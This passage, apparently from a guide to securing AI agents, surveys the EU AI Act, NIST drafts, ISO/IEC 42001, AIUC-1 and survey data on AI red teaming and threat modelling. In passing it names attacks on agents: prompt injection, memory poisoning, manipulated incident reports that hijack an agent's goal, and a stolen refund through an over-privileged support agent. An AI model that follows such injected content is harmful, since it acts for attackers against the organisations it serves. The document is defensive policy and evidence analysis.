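Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, their measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

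A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's main cybersecurity requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.

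The legal categories don't match the shop's sorting by risk. A model that scores job applicants' CVs is likely to be legally high-risk because it affects people's access to work, even if it has no tools. The support agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, although it can pay out thousands of pounds. Legislators classified systems mainly by their effect on health, safety and fundamental rights, so a lawyer's conclusion that an agent isn't high-risk is no reason to skip its threat model.

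#### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find and reduce such risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ComplexDiscovery reports that under the July changes, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, is still due to gain its full powers on 2 August 2026.

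The duty falls on the shop's model supplier, not the shop. It concerns large-scale harm, such as serious damage to public safety, so even thorough testing by the supplier may not cover vouchers.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

In the United States, NIST is preparing two documents that security teams may soon see in contracts. One, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

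The other project is a set of control overlays, each of which selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security measures, for one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents, which would suit the support agent, and one for groups of agents. So far it has released a concept paper and an outline that covers predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026). Organisations can choose which suggestions to adopt.

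Both projects changed their names in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlays changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, while earlier documents kept their old titles. A questionnaire may therefore use either "Cyber SI Profile" or "Cyber AI Profile" for the same project. NIST has not finished the profile or the agent overlay, so a supplier that claims to comply with either should say which draft it means.

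### What customers ask for

For many companies, a large customer is a more immediate concern than a regulator. Suppose the shop offers its support agent to a chain of garden centres, and the chain's security team sends a questionnaire before the contract is signed. Suppliers can often easily answer such questions truthfully without revealing much, so the chain should also ask for evidence.

| Question | Answer that reveals little | Evidence to request |
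|---|---|---|
| Do you train staff in AI security? | Yes, every year | A change that developers made after the last session |
| Have you modelled the threats? | Yes, with the OWASP Top 10 | The data flows, the threats and the date of the last review |
| Do you limit what the agent can do? | Yes, with guardrails | Results of unauthorised requests sent straight to the refund tool |
| Has anyone red-teamed it? | Yes, an independent company | The objectives, version tested, scope and open findings |

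Suppliers tire of answering hundreds of such questions for each customer, so many prefer to show a certificate.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for managing its use of AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, treat those risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An outside body then audits the management system, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, and returns each year for a smaller check.

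The certificate is good evidence that someone is responsible for AI risk and that the organisation reviews it. It doesn't show that anyone has tested a particular agent by attacking it. The organisation also chooses the scope, so the shop could obtain a certificate for its marketing tools and leave out the support agent. The garden-centre chain should read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

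#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. BSI, a British certification company that audits organisations' operational controls for the scheme, says it combines a structured audit with adversarial testing. The Cloud Security Alliance lists safeguards against prompt injection among the subjects of the security assessment. Testers return every quarter between annual audits, which suits agents because developers change them often.

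OWASP's *AIUC-1* crosswalk (25 May 2026) maps the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard to the Agentic Top 10, and vice versa. It identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, monitoring of the system's architecture, proof of where components came from, and schema controls, which restrict the form of data an agent exchanges with other software.

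Some of these gaps concern the support agent's most important protections. The voucher cap is a form of containment, and the stolen refund was possible partly because the agent used one powerful account for every customer. An AIUC-1 certificate may therefore offer less assurance about identity and containment than a buyer would expect from a standard for agents. The standard may have changed since May, so the buyer should ask which version the auditor used and request separate evidence on both.

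### Matching the demands to the stages

Few of these instruments specify exactly what evidence will do. The last column gives examples that a careful assessor could reasonably accept.

| Stage | Instrument | Duty | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | EN 304 223 and UK code, Principle 1 | Train staff in AI security by role | Materials for each role, and permissions that developers removed afterwards |
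| Awareness | AI Act, Article 4 | Support AI literacy | A dated record of the measures and the staff they reached |
| Awareness | EN 304 223 and UK code, Principle 5 | Keep an inventory | An inventory that someone has compared with bills and network logs |
| Sorting by risk | AI Act | Work out whether a system is high-risk | Written reasons, with the system's purpose and users |
| Sorting by risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess AI risks and effects on people | A risk register with owners and review dates |
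| Threat modelling | EN 304 223 and UK code, Principle 3 | Analyse threats, and again when settings change | A dated threat model and its history of changes |
| Control requirements and verification | AI Act, Article 15 | Secure high-risk systems | Requirements, test results and the version tested |
| Red-team testing | EN 304 223 and UK code, Principle 9 | Test security before deployment | A report with objectives, scope, findings and retests |
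| Red-team testing | AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable models against attack | The model provider's documented tests |
| Red-team testing | AIUC-1 | Submit the agent to adversarial testing | The latest quarterly results and the list of attacks |

The shop can reuse most of its existing records for these requirements. Its threat model, control tests and red-team report would cover much of what Principles 3 and 9 require, and the shop could use the same documents to answer much of the garden-centre chain's questionnaire.

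### Do these demands make systems safer?

Critics of compliance argue that organisations learn to pass audits instead of stopping attacks. None of the AI requirements has been in use long enough for anyone to show that it reduces incidents, so the best available evidence comes from older security standards.

A company can meet a required security standard and still be breached. Card companies contractually require shops to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. The American retailer Target received its certification in September 2013. Within three months, attackers who had entered its network with a contractor's login had stolen about 40 million card numbers.

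A single breach is weak evidence against a standard, since even a good one can't stop every attack. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao examined the certification process more systematically in 2019. They built a test online shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, then had six approved scanning services scan it. None fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

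These results are stronger evidence against the checking than against the standard, because the sites were breaking the standard's rules. The scanning services had a reason to be lenient, since the shops seeking certificates were their customers. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificates also pay for their own audits.

Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, has a better record. It requires five basic technical measures, such as installing security updates promptly and restricting administrators' accounts. The British government reports that organisations with these measures make 92% fewer insurance claims. This may be partly because careful organisations are more likely to join, but that alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

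Cyber Essentials requires specific settings that an assessor can check, which may explain its good results. Organisations can more easily meet a duty to train people or maintain a policy without changing anything, as with the annual security course in the phishing study. On that evidence, ETSI's rule on permissions is more likely to prevent a stolen refund than the AI Act's duty on AI literacy.

Audits can also go out of date, because an agent can change the day after one. In January, ETSI (2026) called traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. Its specification TS 104 008 describes automated, continuous assessment instead. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by saving the results of the tests it reruns before each release, so an auditor always has a current record.

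Even weak demands can help an organisation that has done nothing. A company that has to list its AI systems for a questionnaire may discover an agent that nobody was responsible for, and a manager may finally pay for a test because a contract requires it. But filling in forms takes staff time. If the shop's only security engineer spends three weeks on a certificate that doesn't cover the support agent, that leaves three weeks less for examining the refund tool.

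## What surveys and studies show about current practice

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that organisations are more likely to have written a policy on AI than to have tested one of their own AI systems by attacking it. The figures vary widely because the surveys differ in their questions and in the kinds of organisation they cover.

### How far organisations have got

The best official evidence comes from Britain's government-funded *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices or processes to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

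The 24% probably understates the share among businesses that actually use AI, because the group includes businesses that were still deciding whether to use it. Only 21% of all businesses had adopted any AI tools. If every business with security practices was among those adopters, the share of adopters with such practices would be 0.24 × 31 ÷ 21, or about 35%. But "practices or processes" could mean anything from a one-page rule about chatbots to a full red-team test, so the share that has completed any given stage is presumably lower.

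The available figures for the individual stages come from companies that sell security advice or products. IANS, an advisory company, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 113 chief information security officers for IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM paid for it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* gives the IBM study's figures for separate security measures.

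| Stage | IANS | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 60% keep a formal register of approved AI tools; 23% periodically audit their AI inventory | 30% train employees on AI risks; 29% regularly look for unapproved AI |
| Sorting by risk | No figure | 38% have a strict approval process for new AI systems |
| Threat modelling | No figure | No figure |
| Controls | 19% have defences against prompt injection; 15% filter output | 40% control access to AI models and data |
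| Red-team testing | 16% use AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 25% use adversarial testing or red teaming |
| Retesting | No figure | No figure |

A register of approved tools is also weaker than an inventory because it omits tools that nobody approved, such as the shop's warehouse script. About 68 of the 113 security chiefs had a register, but only about 26 audited their inventory from time to time.

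The figures for red-team testing differ less than they appear to. If the 113 were a random sample, the 95% interval around 16% would be 10% to 24%, which nearly reaches the 25% in the IBM study. IANS also reports that 71% had not yet tested their AI systems in this way, so the other 29% may have, some perhaps only once rather than regularly. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) similarly reports that more than three quarters of the organisations in the previous IBM study did no adversarial testing of their models. These figures suggest that between a sixth and a third of fairly large organisations have red-teamed an AI system, as respondents understood the term.

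It's less clear whether practice is improving. In the IBM study, red teaming rose from 22% to 25% in a year, while the other five measures Ponemon tracked in both years fell. Staff training, for example, dropped from 36% to 30%. ComplexDiscovery points out that Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the drop doesn't mean any company stopped training people. The World Economic Forum's survey of 804 executives, academics and others did find improvement. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that nearly twice as many respondents as a year earlier had a process for assessing the security of AI tools.

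#### What the wording does to the answer

In a survey by Databarracks, a British supplier of business-continuity services, 85% of organisations said they assess AI risk at least once a year, according to CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*. This is far higher than the government's 24%, but the two surveys asked very different questions. "AI risk" can include criminals using AI to write phishing emails, which an organisation may discuss every year without having examined its own chatbot. Organisation size also matters. In the government's survey, 84% of large businesses had given staff any cyber security training in the past year, compared with 14% of businesses with fewer than ten employees.

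The sponsor can also influence what a survey measures. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025 for a study that Google funded, using a questionnaire that Google helped to write. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) reports that only 26% had comprehensive policies for governing AI security, by their own account. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) promotes the finding that organisations with formal governance are twice as likely to adopt agents. Google sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in that comparison. Asking whether those organisations had fewer incidents would have been at least as useful.

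#### The two missing figures

The use of threat modelling can only be estimated from the services that suppliers sell. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) is a government-funded survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services in Britain. Penetration testing was among the three most common services for every part of the government's AI security code. Threat modelling also appeared often, but less consistently. Half of the companies referred to the code or the matching European standard when designing or selling services. The survey covers only services for sale, so it would miss development teams that do their own threat modelling.

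No survey seems to measure how many organisations repeat a red-team test after a repair. If only a minority have run a first test, the share that has retested must be smaller still. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser at IANS, recommends automating AI red teaming so that it runs at every release, with regression tests, and says more mature testing may need to look like this.

### What holds teams back

Researchers began studying these obstacles before chatbots were common. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Almost nine in ten lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, while its detailed results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer the question satisfactorily. Only five organisations had a working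 knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

Most of these organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as health care and banking, so others were probably further behind.

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for better tools and a shared catalogue of attacks. MITRE now publishes such a catalogue, ATLAS, and the testing tools PyRIT and garak are free to download. A lack of tools can therefore no longer be the main reason that most of the security chiefs in the 2026 survey had never run an adversarial test. In the same survey, 37% said such testing wasn't currently a priority.

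#### Skills

People who build models and people who defend systems often have separate training. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that those with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no detectable difference. The finding is plausible, but the sample is very small and the study made six such comparisons. The usual correction for six comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither result for a security background (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) meets it.

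The larger studies that Kakkad and colleagues review are better evidence for the same idea. One, with 72 participants, found that practitioners had little awareness of security threats because they put making the product work first. Another, based on 21 interviews, pointed to a lack of exposure to attacks and the tools for studying them. A third found that staff at small companies confused attacks on the model with ordinary security problems.

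#### Ownership and time

Individual departments often bring AI into an organisation before the security team hears about it. IANS describes security leaders as responsible for decisions they didn't make. In the IBM study, only 19% of organisations reported that the people who govern AI and the people who secure it worked together on oversight.

Red-teamers inside companies face similar problems. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage this work, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. They found that organisational resistance and inertia made testing less effective, that some testers were marginalised, and that subtler harms to vulnerable users stayed invisible until after release. Ren, Cheon and Li recommend testing throughout development instead of just before launch. Most of the interviewees look for harmful text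 and images, so their accounts of organisational problems are probably more relevant to an agent that pays refunds than their accounts of particular harms.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda aimed mainly at AI laboratories, says that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the lack of enforcement would help to explain why retests rarely appear in surveys.

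Customers' reluctance is also a factor. About half of the providers that DSIT surveyed said that clients with little interest thought their existing security was enough, or underestimated how likely or damaging a breach would be. These providers have an interest in clients worrying more, but they also hear clients' reasons directly.

#### Suppliers

Many organisations can't inspect the model they depend on. In 2020, some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their machine-learning provider to have dealt with attacks already. Such trust is still common. Only 15% of British businesses formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Purchases may also go ahead despite objections. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told the government's interviewers that it had adopted new customer-records software without multi-factor authentication,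 although the interviewee had raised the problem at the start.

Buying AI from an outside vendor doesn't seem to eliminate security incidents. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* reports similar incident rates for open-source AI and vendor-supplied AI.

#### Unclear success

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-team tests, so a manager who asks whether a test went well may not get a clear answer. Companies also keep most of this work confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to observe good practice. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers therefore interviewed 22 practitioners. They based the questions on datasets and articles the participants had already published, to discourage them from describing an idealised version of their work. This is a sensible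 precaution, but it favours people who publish their work, which hired testers probably don't do.

#### How practitioners use lists

Researchers have mostly seen lists used as yardsticks and prompts. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), seven members of a small company's development team rated three threat-modelling methods on criteria such as whether they found important threats, suggested clear remedies and revealed threats the team would have missed. The team had first read a report on each method's results, including how many entries of the LLM Top 10 it had covered, so a method may have been rated higher just for matching the list.

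*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) asked staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, to name their own concerns about language models before showing them five prepared risks. An organisation could run its threat-modelling meetings in the same order, starting with what people already know about the system and then turning to the risk list.

Practitioners' fears can also be a poor guide to what goes wrong. In 2020, the interviewees chose from a list the attack that would hurt them most. Poisoned training data was the most common choice, and nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on the software a system depends on. In the 2026 IBM study, the two most common causes of attacks on AI were compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). The technology changed a great deal between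 the two studies, and the 2020 question was about harm, not frequency. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about a ranking based three-quarters on a vote.

### What companies publish about their use of the lists

Published examples are easier to find than surveys, but almost all come from companies with a commercial interest. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to OWASP's guidance on agent threats or build it into their products. Microsoft's account is the most detailed.

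In *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, Microsoft says that members of its AI red team helped review the Agentic Top 10 before publication and that two of them sat on a review board. The rest of the post matches the list's entries to features of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Agent 365, its product for supervising them. Some of these features are specific enough to check. For example, a customer could test in an afternoon that an agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it.

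Other matches are looser.

| Entry | Feature that Microsoft cites | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Staff can disable or restrict an agent | Whether an agent can recognise a forged message in the first place |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Controls that prevent data leaks and detect risky interactions | Whether a person will still approve a convincing but harmful request |
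| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | None in the post, which links to a separate summary of controls | Whether false content can steer later tasks |

The post contains no test results, so a buyer can't tell how often any of these features stops an attack. It is most useful as a list of settings to ask about.

A second Microsoft post, *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026), is more informative about daily practice. It covers ten mistakes that Microsoft staff repeatedly see in customers' agents, such as sharing an agent too widely, letting people use it without logging in, or giving it excessive privileges. It also supplies searches that customers can run to find each mistake. So the product offers safe settings that customers often don't use. *Securing Copilot Studio*, by Pluto Security, a company that sells protection for such tools, attributes part of the problem to the product's permissive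 defaults, which leave most security decisions to whoever builds the agent.

*Mapping to OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from the much smaller vendor SV0, applies the list to one system, in which ServiceNow software assigns incidents to staff using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. For each entry, a table names the component concerned and a concrete failure. Under goal hijack, for example, manipulated details in an incident report could cause the system to send the incident to the wrong person or skip a check. Naming such failures is a better use of the list, and the beginning of a threat model. The table's last column is a worse use, because it scores SV0's own product against its rivals. SV0 awarded the points itself and put its product ahead by 3 to 2 on goal hijack.

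### Whether any of this reduces harm

No study has yet compared later incidents at organisations that went through these stages with those at similar organisations that didn't. The nearest evidence comes from the IBM data. About 21% of the 602 organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% had access controls.

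These percentages allow a rough comparison. About 126 organisations had an AI incident, of which 10 had the controls and 116 didn't. In the full sample, about 241 had controls and 361 didn't. The incident rates are therefore

with controls: 10 ÷ 241 ≈ 4%

without controls: 116 ÷ 361 ≈ 32%

There are good reasons to doubt the eightfold difference. "Access controls" may not have meant the same thing in both questions, since the one about victims included the word "proper". People who have just had an incident are also likely to decide that their controls weren't proper. Careful organisations tend to do many other things well, which may explain part of the difference. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the data can't show what prevents breaches in general.

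The study's cost figures have the same problem. Breaches cost about $254,000 less than average at organisations that built security into software development, and about $226,000 less at those that managed identities and access. ComplexDiscovery stresses that the study measured each factor in isolation and doesn't establish causes. The published figures don't include a saving from red-team tests.

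Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications and plug-ins, which were among the most common causes. This suggests that an organisation that judged risks by frequency alone would underestimate prompt injection. Neither average is a sound basis for a small business's planning. In the British government's survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and the costliest 5% of cases started at £4,000.

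Microsoft's earlier software security programme is a more encouraging precedent. After a computer worm hit its server software in 2001, Microsoft stopped new development for two months to fix known flaws, and then introduced a standard process for writing secure software. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, cite 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000. The products differed in other ways, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look, but a 91% drop is hard to explain by these factors alone. If the process reduced vulnerabilities, it did so through a set of changes to how engineers worked, and reading a list was at most a small part of it.

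### Two decades of the web Top 10

OWASP published its first Top 10 for web applications in 2003, so awareness of the list has had time to affect practice. Veracode, which scans other companies' code, reported in 2025 that 52% of applications passed its test for flaws on that list, up from 32% five years earlier. Over the same period, the average time to fix a flaw rose from 171 days to 252. Veracode's customers pay to have their code checked, so they are probably more careful than most companies.

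Injection, which includes SQL injection, ranked first on OWASP's web list from 2010 to 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. The list may have contributed to this fall by making the problem widely known. But programming frameworks also began to use parameterised queries by default, which protected even developers who had never heard of OWASP, and the card industry's rules required many shops to address injection. Nobody can separate these causes, because there was no comparable group of developers without the list.

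Broken access control, the fault in the shop's refund tool, lets people see or do things they have no right to. It rose from fifth place in 2017 to first in 2021 and has stayed there. Developers have known about it for decades and can prevent it with ordinary code, but no framework can supply the access rules, because only the organisation knows who should be allowed to do what.

The comparison with web applications is therefore discouraging for prompt injection, which still has no equivalent of the parameterised query. It is less relevant to agents' permissions, which developers can already restrict if someone works out what those permissions should be.

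Testing directly whether the stages reduce incidents would require a large sample. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a serious AI incident each year, and going through all the stages halves that to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group, or 1,800 in total, which is three times the IBM sample. Insurers are probably best placed to run such a study, since they already know which customers made a claim and could ask customers at renewal whether they had tested their agents.
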